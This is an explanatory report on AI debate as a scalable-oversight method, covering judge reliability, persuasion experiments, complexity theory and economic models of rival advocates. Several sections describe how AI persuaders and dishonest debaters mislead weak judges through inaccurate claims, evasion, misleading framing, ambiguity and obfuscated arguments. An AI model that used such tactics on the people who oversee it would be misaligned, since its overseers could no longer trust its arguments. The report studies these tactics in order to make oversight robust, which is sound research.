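# Whether Debate Between Rival AI Advisers Makes Their Arguments Evidence Again

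## What a debate between AI advisers is meant to add to an argument

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check themselves. It is part of research on "scalable oversight", which looks for ways for people to supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. Debate could also help anyone who takes advice from such a system, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents it as a safe way to get advice from highly capable AI. In this report, "debater" means a system taking part in a debate, and "adviser" means the same system when the subject is the advice it gives.

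Debate adds a second adviser because a single adviser, if skilled enough, could make a persuasive case for whatever conclusion it was defending. A listener who knows this has little reason to change their mind when they find the case persuasive.

### When being convinced is no evidence

Evidential value is how much an observation should change the probability that someone gives to a claim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds, where the odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p):

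odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The observation here is that an adviser argued for a claim and convinced the listener. If the adviser manages this 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio of the two rates is 3, and a listener who gave the claim a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) should now give it about 43% (odds of 3 to 4). If the adviser manages it 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the listener should stay at 20%, however good the argument seemed.

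A highly persuasive adviser's success can still be evidence that its claim is true. An adviser that convinced people of true claims 99% of the time and of false ones 33% of the time would also have a ratio of 3, so its success would be as strong evidence as the less persuasive adviser's. Success stops being evidence only when the two rates are equal. That can happen even if the adviser never lies, because it can select true facts that lead people to a false conclusion.

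Two large experiments on single AI persuaders give some evidence of how close real systems come to that point. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told each model in advance which position to argue for and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted participants' ratings 8.3 points relative to a control group, while models told to supply facts and evidence shifted them 10.6 points, a 27% larger effect.

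The same instruction made the models less accurate. The team checked 466,769 factual claims from these conversations and rated 81% accurate overall. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the others. In one of the studies, the share for GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56%. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of saying so much. When the team explicitly told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive.

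Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by about 6 points, and by about 4 after the debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Most of this advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems said. An AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, but about 12 when limited to human typing speed and message length, and its lead over the debaters who had practised then disappeared. Listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made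 things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with as much persuasion as accurate ones.

Neither experiment measured a likelihood ratio. Political positions have no agreed correct answers, and nobody compared how far one model could move people towards a true claim and towards its false opposite. The effects were also modest compared with those of the thought experiment's adviser, who can convince anyone of anything. People shifted by about ten points on a hundred-point scale, and in the 2026 experiment the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. But if accuracy has so little to do with how convinced people are, then being convinced can be only weak evidence of accuracy, which is the worrying part of the thought experiment.

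### How a debate and a consultancy run

The proposal is to change the situation in which the adviser argues. In the version that Irving and colleagues set out, a debate has five parts:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

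"AI Safety via Debate" suggests instructing the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". The debate is intended mainly for training. A model would argue both sides against itself many times, as game-playing programs do in Go, and people could then use its opening answers without running the debate. In practice, therefore, setting two advisers against each other is often the same as making one adviser argue both sides. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

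In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave two debaters a short story that the judge could not read, a hard question about it and two possible answers. The judge first assigned a probability to each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the debaters and the judge took turns. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted verbatim from the story, and software marked the quotations so that the judge could trust them. After each round the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to stop or take a small penalty for another round. The scoring rule rewarded judges for reporting what they believed.

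To find out what the opponent in a debate contributes, one has to test the setup without one. Michael and colleagues called this version "consultancy". A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. A coin toss decides whether the consultant is assigned the right or the wrong answer. The consultant gets twice the space of a single debater, so that the judge can read as much per round as in a debate.

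Consultancy is a laboratory version of the thought experiment. A consultant who won every time would leave the judge right exactly half the time, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) adds this point (100% wins, 50% accuracy) to its plot of judges' accuracy against AI consultants' success. The real consultants came closer to it as they became more persuasive, because judges became less accurate. Human consultants had not reached it in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study. Those arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so if the honest ones had always succeeded, being convinced would have had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, the highest possible. That would raise a 20% prior to about 38%.

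Comparing debate with consultancy favours debate, however. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and real advisers do not choose their recommendations at random. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, avoided this problem by also letting the consultant choose its side. An adviser's choice is itself evidence, as reliable as the adviser is accurate. But Kenton and colleagues found that the conversation afterwards added nothing to that evidence, because AI judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent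 argued back, the judges followed correct choices slightly less often but rejected incorrect ones much more often.

Unlike a consultancy, a debate gives the judge a case for each answer and rebuttals to each case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two with a "double consultancy", which shows the judge speeches for both answers but no rebuttals. Any advantage that debate has over double consultancy comes from refutation rather than just from hearing both sides.

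### What a verdict is worth

Suppose that the judge of a debate reaches the right verdict with probability a, whichever side is true. If the claim is true, the judge finds for it with probability a. If the claim is false, the judge finds for it only by mistake, with probability 1 − a. A verdict in favour of the claim therefore has the likelihood ratio

a / (1 − a)

and a verdict against it has the inverse, (1 − a)/a. Take a claim that someone thinks 20% likely, with odds of 0.25. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to about 27%. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, which raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability to about 69%.

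| Judge's reliability (a) | Likelihood ratio | 20% prior after a verdict for the claim | 20% prior after a verdict against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 14% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| 99% | 99 | 96% | 0.3% |

A judge who is right 60% of the time helps very little. If a claim has a prior probability of 20%, the judge's verdict has to be more than 80% reliable before a finding for the claim makes it more likely than not. In general, the verdict's reliability has to exceed one minus the prior, so less likely claims need more reliable judges.

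The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever side is true. A judge who favours affirmative answers might be right 95% of the time when the claim is true and 65% of the time when it is false. On a balanced set of questions this judge scores 80%, so the formula gives a ratio of 4. The real ratio for a favourable verdict is 0.95/0.35, or about 2.7, which raises a 20% prior to 40% instead of 50%. An unfavourable verdict from the same judge is stronger evidence than the formula implies. Average accuracy, the figure that most experiments report, does not show this difference.

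It also matters that the judge starts out neutral. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judges knew nothing about the stories, and in 91% of cases they put their initial probability between 45% and 55%, so the final verdict reflected what happened in the debate. A judge's firm opinions would influence the verdict, so someone who already shares those opinions and updates on the verdict would count them twice.

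### Verdicts and understanding

Debate might restore either of two things, and people often confuse them when arguing about it. The first is the value of the verdict. Anyone can estimate how reliable verdicts are by running debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right. People can then rely on the result without following the arguments. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur Go player watching two professionals play a single game. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the stronger player.

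The other addition is the judge's own understanding. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the New York University experiments, hopes that people will rely on an answer only when the judge fully understands why it is correct. Such a judge might think that one debater had answered every point and been much clearer than the other, but still put the probability at 50–50 because the case was incomplete. Many debates would end undecided, which Bowman accepts in order to be right in the rest. He regards the opponent's criticism and the demand for understanding as partly redundant safeguards, and wants both because the demand alone would rely too heavily on human reasoning being infallible.

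A judge can reach a reliable verdict without understanding much about why it is right. Michael and colleagues noticed that their consultants quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did, and suggested that this was because a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, even if no quotation supports it. A judge who relies on the missing refutation has grounds for thinking the claim true but may have no idea why it is. Conversely, in the 2026 persuasion experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the listener's sense of having learned a lot. The feeling of having understood is also evidence with its own likelihood ratio, and a lone persuader can apparently produce it as easily with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

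A track record comes from questions that somebody can already answer, but people want an adviser for questions that nobody can. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, observed in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the tests so far had clearly right or wrong answers. Bowman calls it a big open question whether skill at judging checkable subjects transfers to harder ones. Someone who really understands an argument doesn't need a track record, just as someone who has checked a proof need not ask how often its author is right. But this kind of understanding is possible only where a human can follow the argument.

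Most of the disagreement over debate is about how reliable it remains as the questions get harder and the debaters more capable. The most hopeful position is that debate makes arguments evidence again in general. Irving and colleagues state it most strongly, hypothesising that optimal play yields honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities. A more limited position is that debate does this only for some kinds of question. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate's advantage over a judge answering unaided depends on the type of task. The sceptical position is that debate restores no evidential value once the debaters far surpass the judge, because its reliability then falls towards 50%. Bowman is not a sceptic, but he concedes that his method fails if the simplest correct argument is too complex for any human judge, and that blind spots that no training removes could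 undermine it altogether.

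## The case for debate: lying is harder than refuting a lie

The hopeful view of debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a debater who argues for a false answer will usually lose to one who exposes it. Verdicts will then favour true answers more often than false ones, which gives them a likelihood ratio above 1. The three researchers treat the claim as something to test in each setting, not as proven, and support it with worked examples, a mathematical analogy and one small experiment. Economists had already been studying rival human advocates for over thirty years, and their results help show when the claim should hold.

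### Why the liar has the harder job

Irving and colleagues introduce debate by ranking tasks according to how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, and an AI system can learn them by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too difficult to demonstrate but easy to judge. Answers to still harder questions may contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but the person might not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw was real. In a debate, the two systems therefore take turns answering each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the person to settle.

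A liar is at a disadvantage because every statement has to withstand attack, and the opponent can choose which one to attack. Irving and colleagues want the judge of an AI debate to rule for Alice if she shows that one of Bob's points is misleading, even if she has ignored the rest of what he said. Judges in debating competitions, by contrast, penalise a team that leaves any of the other side's arguments unanswered.

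This rule has drawbacks, including some for honest debaters. A judge may find it unnatural, and may go on believing Bob's one emotionally convincing point after Alice has exposed a weaker one. It also suits some arguments badly, because a good case often combines many pieces of weak evidence, any of which could be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper replied that even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about as often as underconfident. The opponent can then attack only the most overstated point, so answers that depend on many weak considerations would lose more often than they should.

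Neither debater has to lie, since both can give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone). They also hope that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium and produce systems about as capable as those trained without safeguards. For experiments, however, they recommend assigning one side to lie. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that has learned to play well should be honest.

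### One path through an argument

The main illustration is a debate about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. The person cannot tell whether somewhere else would be better, so Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer and puts him ahead. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The person had forgotten about the passport, so Alaska now looks like the right answer. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali is ahead again. The debate continues until one side can think of nothing more that would change the person's mind, and resigns.

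If a debater would gain from another good reply but has none to offer, that is a better sign that the debate should end than the person's confidence. Confidence is a poor guide because the person doesn't know what the next reply will be. Bali might have seemed obviously right after Bob's first move, and Alaska after Alice's objection.

The debaters leave out most of the relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. The full reason for the right answer is a tree containing every relevant point, every reply to it and every reply to those replies. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but the judge can still learn something about the rest because each debater chose the branch that seemed best for its own side. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she should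 have used it, so when the passport objection fails, her others would probably have failed too. She also cannot answer Bali with Hawaii, because she would be conceding that Alaska was not the best answer, and she would lose.

The reliability of this inference depends on the players' skill. As the commenter pointed out, a strong Alice would have foreseen the expedited passport and would not have raised the objection. Irving replied that the example was overly simple and that he too was dissatisfied with the available picture of what near-perfect debates would look like. He recommended thinking about debates of two to four steps with more realistic counterarguments.

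A debater may also argue that the question has no clear answer. Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and the judge should reward her unless Bob can name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues want this option because a question that is too hard might otherwise produce a confident wrong answer. They concede that they could only partly check whether debaters were using it properly. It would be obvious if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but much less obvious if they should have done so and no opponent managed to show it.

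Another of their examples adds a fact the judge can check. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide which it is. Each debater can say anything but can reveal only one pixel. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle she has drawn is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the picture shows a dog, cannot admit there is an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent something about those pixels too, and each invention has to fit the surrounding picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel for which Bob has no plausible story, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

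The one pixel constrains Bob even if nobody reveals it. If Alice names a pixel's colour and Bob does not reveal his pixel to contradict her, he has in effect admitted that she is right. A small amount of checkable evidence can therefore support many more claims. Irving and colleagues played the game informally on a website and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew what they were doing, but they left formal tests for later. They also warned that success in debates about pictures of cats and dogs would not show that debate works for complex moral questions.

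### What a limited judge can settle

In the mathematical part of the case, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues then compare the questions that the judge can settle with different amounts of help.

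Without help, the judge can settle only questions that it can work out quickly, a class that computer scientists call P. With one argument from one adviser, it can settle questions in NP, whose "yes" answers have a proof that is quick to check, however hard the proof was to find. For example, a completed sudoku takes only a minute or two to check, even if it took hours to solve.

Some questions have no such proof. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in some board game. Naming a good opening move does not settle it, because the opponent may have a good reply. The claim is that the first player has an opening move such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first player has a good next move, and so on until the first player wins. Writing this out could take more positions than anyone could read. But two strong players can test the claim by playing the game. If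 the first player can force a win, that player will win against anyone, and the judge only has to know the rules and see who won.

| Help given to the judge | What has to be true for a "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge accepts the question as it stands | P |
| One argument | There is an argument that the judge accepts | NP |
| An argument and a reply | There is an argument that the judge accepts whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
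| A debate whose length grows polynomially with the question | There is an argument such that, for every reply, there is an answer, and so on | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe it includes far more, although nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly in a debate of polynomial length.

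One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She gives the true figure of four for 1 to 8, so she has to claim three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob challenges that half. Alice truthfully claims one prime from 9 to 12, which leaves her claiming two from 13 to 16, where there is only one. Bob challenges again, and she claims one in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. When Bob challenges the last pair, Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime. The judge checks that number and finds that it isn't prime, so Bob wins.

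The judge has checked four sums and tested one number. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob could not have won. Each extra division doubles the range the method covers, so 20 divisions are enough for numbers up to about a million, and about 330 for numbers of up to 100 digits, which nobody could count one by one. The method also works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

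But Bob has to know which half contains the false figure, so in effect he must have counted the primes himself. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess at each division, and with 20 divisions he would find the one false figure about once in a million debates. This is the weakness behind obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find with the effort available. The judge must also be right about the last small question. A judge who believed that 15 was prime would rule for Alice, and nothing earlier in the debate would correct the mistake.

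The theorem guarantees that each problem has some suitable judge, but it does not show that a particular judge, such as a person, is suitable. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold. They call the whole argument an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

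They also found that their method for simulations fails when each step involves chance. Alice could choose outcomes that are individually plausible but would almost never occur together, and Bob would have no single false step to point to. They suggest partial remedies but leave the problem open. This problem matters for advice because many forecasts people want from an adviser involve chance at every step.

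### The digit-image experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, without people or language, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random non-zero pixels, and 48.2% of the time when given four.

In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They announced their digits, then took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, up to the same total of six or four. They could not misreport a pixel. The judge chose whichever of the two digits it considered more likely. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so the experiment came close to testing perfect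 play against a fallible judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, lie not fixed in advance | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Judges do better when choosing between two digits than among ten, but that alone does not explain the improvement. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The honest player's advantage was much smaller when the liar did not have to commit to a lie in advance and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. This supports the argument from the holiday example that debates can be short because each side has to stay with one answer.

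If the judge's mistakes had been spread evenly across the digits, 88.9% accuracy would have given a verdict a likelihood ratio of about 8. But the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, so a verdict for 8 was weaker evidence than a verdict for most other digits. The researchers suspected that these lies succeeded because players could reveal only non-zero pixels. An honest player could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules did not allow it. Later experiments with human judges and arguments in words test the central claim much more directly.

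### How little the judge has to read

Even if a limited judge can settle hard questions, the debates might be too long for anyone to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge needs to see. They define the "debate query complexity" of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must inspect, in the question's data and the transcript combined, so that the honest debater can always force the right verdict.

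Their main theorem is that, for every question debate can settle efficiently, this number is only proportional to the logarithm of the length of the data. The converse also holds, so the questions a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because the judge may also use a fixed piece of extra information for each input length.

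The proof uses a procedure called cross-examination. The two sides first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step that does not follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, looks up the result of that step and the two values that went into it, and checks whether the step is correct. Pointing to one step among a million takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and looking up the three values takes three more. The judge therefore reads 23 bits of a transcript that may be millions of bits long.

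Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise this as around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But that figure is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input. Their upper bound depends on how many steps the judge's own calculation would have taken, and would be about 43 if that number were the square of the input's length. Both figures are negligible beside a million. They also show that a judge who picks bits at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, can do at most slightly better than the minimum.

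The judge can read so little because Bob has done the searching. This makes the procedure depend on Bob even more than an ordinary debate does. If he misses the faulty step or chooses not to mention it, nothing else the judge reads will reveal it. The judge also learns almost nothing about why the answer is right, so the theorem concerns only the value of the verdict.

It also doesn't follow that a person could supervise an AI system by reading 23 bits. Cross-examination requires someone to write out the judge's calculation step by step, and nobody can do that for a human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, when the debaters have limited computing power, and when real language models do the debating.

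### What economists know about rival advocates

Economists have studied a similar situation, in which people with a stake in a decision give information to the person making it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between such people brings out all the relevant information. They assumed the information was verifiable, so the parties could leave out facts but could not get away with false claims.

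They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant factors and what the parties want may not need competition, because such a person can treat missing evidence as a sign that it was unfavourable. For someone less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not enough in general. But it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

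Debate depends on the result about opposed interests because the judge knows less than the debaters. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement, the underlying condition is that someone must want the truth known, whatever it is. A zero-sum debate between two possible answers meets this condition because one side always gains if the judge learns which answer is right.

However, advisers can often make false statements, so the comparison is weakest in its assumption that statements are verifiable. Vaccari (2023) notes that the reassuring result holds when the deterrents to misreporting are prohibitive, and that in many situations they are moderate enough for people to misreport. A language model can produce a false sentence as easily as a true one, so in a debate the deterrent has to come from the opponent's ability to expose the lie.

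Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied how much speakers must be able to prove for a listener to learn the truth. In their model, several informed and self-interested speakers address an uninformed decision-maker in turn and can prove only some of what they say. Lipman and Seppi looked for "robust" rules of inference, which lead the decision-maker to the whole truth even when the decision-maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the decision-maker knows that the speakers' preferences conflict.

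Suppose a judge believes the first speaker unless the second proves the claim false. The first speaker never has to prove anything. The judge will reject false claims as long as each one has a disproof that the second speaker knows and wants to give. In the cat-and-dog game, the single pixel serves as the disproof. This argument is probably the best independent support for the central claim, because it suggests that debate can work even when the judge can't check most of what the debaters say. However, the judge will believe any false claim that the second speaker cannot disprove.

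Competition can also reduce the information people get. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either publish a trial that reveals whether its drug works for each patient, or publish nothing. The table gives the share of patients who buy each drug, with company 1 first.

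| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 publishes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 publishes a trial | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both published than if neither did. If they colluded to maximise their combined sales, they would publish both trials, so rivalry leaves patients worse informed than collusion would.

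The result changes if each company can also publish a trial of its rival's drug. Each then wants to expose the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each party, whatever the others disclose, can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. If this condition holds, competition never leaves people with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. If it fails, competition leaves people with less for some preferences the parties might have. The guarantee is modest, because people can have as much information as collusion would give them and still not have the whole truth.

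Under this condition, each debater needs access to the evidence against its opponent as well as the evidence for itself. Debaters who have read the same story have that access, but two suppliers bidding for a contract may not. A participant in the discussion of the 2018 paper gave the example of a supplier who says that its product is made of baby unicorns, a claim that a rival who has never seen the factory cannot refute. AI debaters might start with the same public information, but one could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, and the other might not have time to repeat it. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, although not necessarily to refute.

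*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2017), a companion paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, is more encouraging about opposed interests. It shows that the possible equilibria tend towards full disclosure as two advocates' interests become more opposed, although even complete opposition does not guarantee it. Suppose each advocate's reward rises linearly with the probability that the judge gives to its side. In this model the advocates decide what to investigate before they know what they will find, and on average new evidence does not change a rational judge's probability. Neither advocate expects to gain from investigating, so they may reveal nothing. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium when rewards depend on the judge's beliefs in a sufficiently non-linear way. A debater that already knows the answer has a stronger reason to reveal it, but the result shows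 that disclosure can depend on the scoring rule as well as on the conflict of interest.

Both papers assume that the judge can process any amount of information without effort and that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. People can't process information that way. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested seem to have owed much of their advantage over people to how much they said. Strict limits on length, which Irving and colleagues included from the start, address part of this problem. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* also assumes that the advocates disclose their evidence at the same time. When they take turns, as debaters do, each may withhold something useful because mentioning it would lead the other to reveal something more damaging.

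A laboratory experiment with people found that opposition helped, but did not produce the full disclosure that the theory predicted. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), one sender wanted a receiver to guess red, and in some sessions a second sender wanted the receiver to guess blue. Adding the second sender gave the receiver more information in total, made the first sender rely less on a noisy signal, and raised the receiver's earnings.

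### The assumptions behind the case

The examples, the theorems and the economic models support the central claim only under certain conditions. Together, the case for debate needs the following to be true:

1. The debaters' interests really are opposed, so that neither gains by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes. Training two copies of one model against each other does not by itself guarantee this.
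2. The debaters are about equally strong, and an honest one can find the flaw in any false argument in the time available. An obfuscated argument breaks this condition even when both sides know that it contains a mistake.
3. Each debater can get at the evidence against the other, including the results of any calculation that the other relies on.
4. Some evidence is beyond the debaters' power to fake. In the experiments this was a pixel or a verified quotation. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.
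5. The question can be narrowed down, one challenge at a time, to something small enough for the judge to decide. This is easiest when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works for judgements that weigh many different considerations.
6. The judge decides the last small question correctly and lets it settle the debate, even when the result contradicts what the judge believed at the start.
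7. Training produces debaters that play well enough for the theory to apply. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to one that has started lying again. They also have no proof that debaters who play nearly perfectly will be nearly honest.

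## The case against: false arguments that nobody can refute in time

The case for debate depends on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in a false argument before the debate ends. A team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving tested this in 2019 and 2020 with people as both debaters and judge. They found rules that countered most of the dishonest debaters' tricks, but none that countered long arguments containing an error neither debater could locate. This is sceptics' best reason to doubt that debate makes arguments evidence again.

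### Physics debates between people

*Writeup*, an account of work that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues did in late 2019, treats human experts as stand-ins for highly capable AI. If someone hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy or wrong answers. Rules that make the physicist honest might do the same for an AI system. If no rules can keep physicists honest, it is unlikely that any would work on a system that knows more physics than anyone.

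In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew little physics. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the ice's weight doesn't change when it melts.

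The first debates were free exchanges of messages of up to 350 characters, which the team showed to online workers. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing or only a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, but the debates were also unreliable when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team therefore stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and aimed for judges to read for at most ten minutes and choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio above 9. When a debate failed, the team identified the trick that had worked, changed the rules and tried again.

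### The tricks and the rules that answered them

The simplest trick was to evade questions. Dishonest debaters ignored them, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Both sides ended up repeating the most compelling part of their case. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. The next round is about one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater can no longer win by steering attention away from a weak point.

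Misleading framing was harder to counter. A dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way and make claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only attack individual claims had nothing false to attack. The team made both debaters present a case for their own answer at the same time, so that the dishonest debater could not decide how everyone approached the problem. They later added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have claimed. The honest debater can choose to debate that question and explain why the true claims mislead.

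Dividing the debate into small parts made a third trick, ambiguity, more effective. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" might mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone displaces more water, but the water would spill over only if the displacement of ice and air together increased, which it doesn't. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain this in 250 characters to a judge who knew little physics. The judge couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have so little space.

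The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The 2026 proof about how little a judge needs to read uses the same name for a different procedure. The saved copy has no record of later attacks on the argument, so it can't tell which meaning would be convenient. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increased. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

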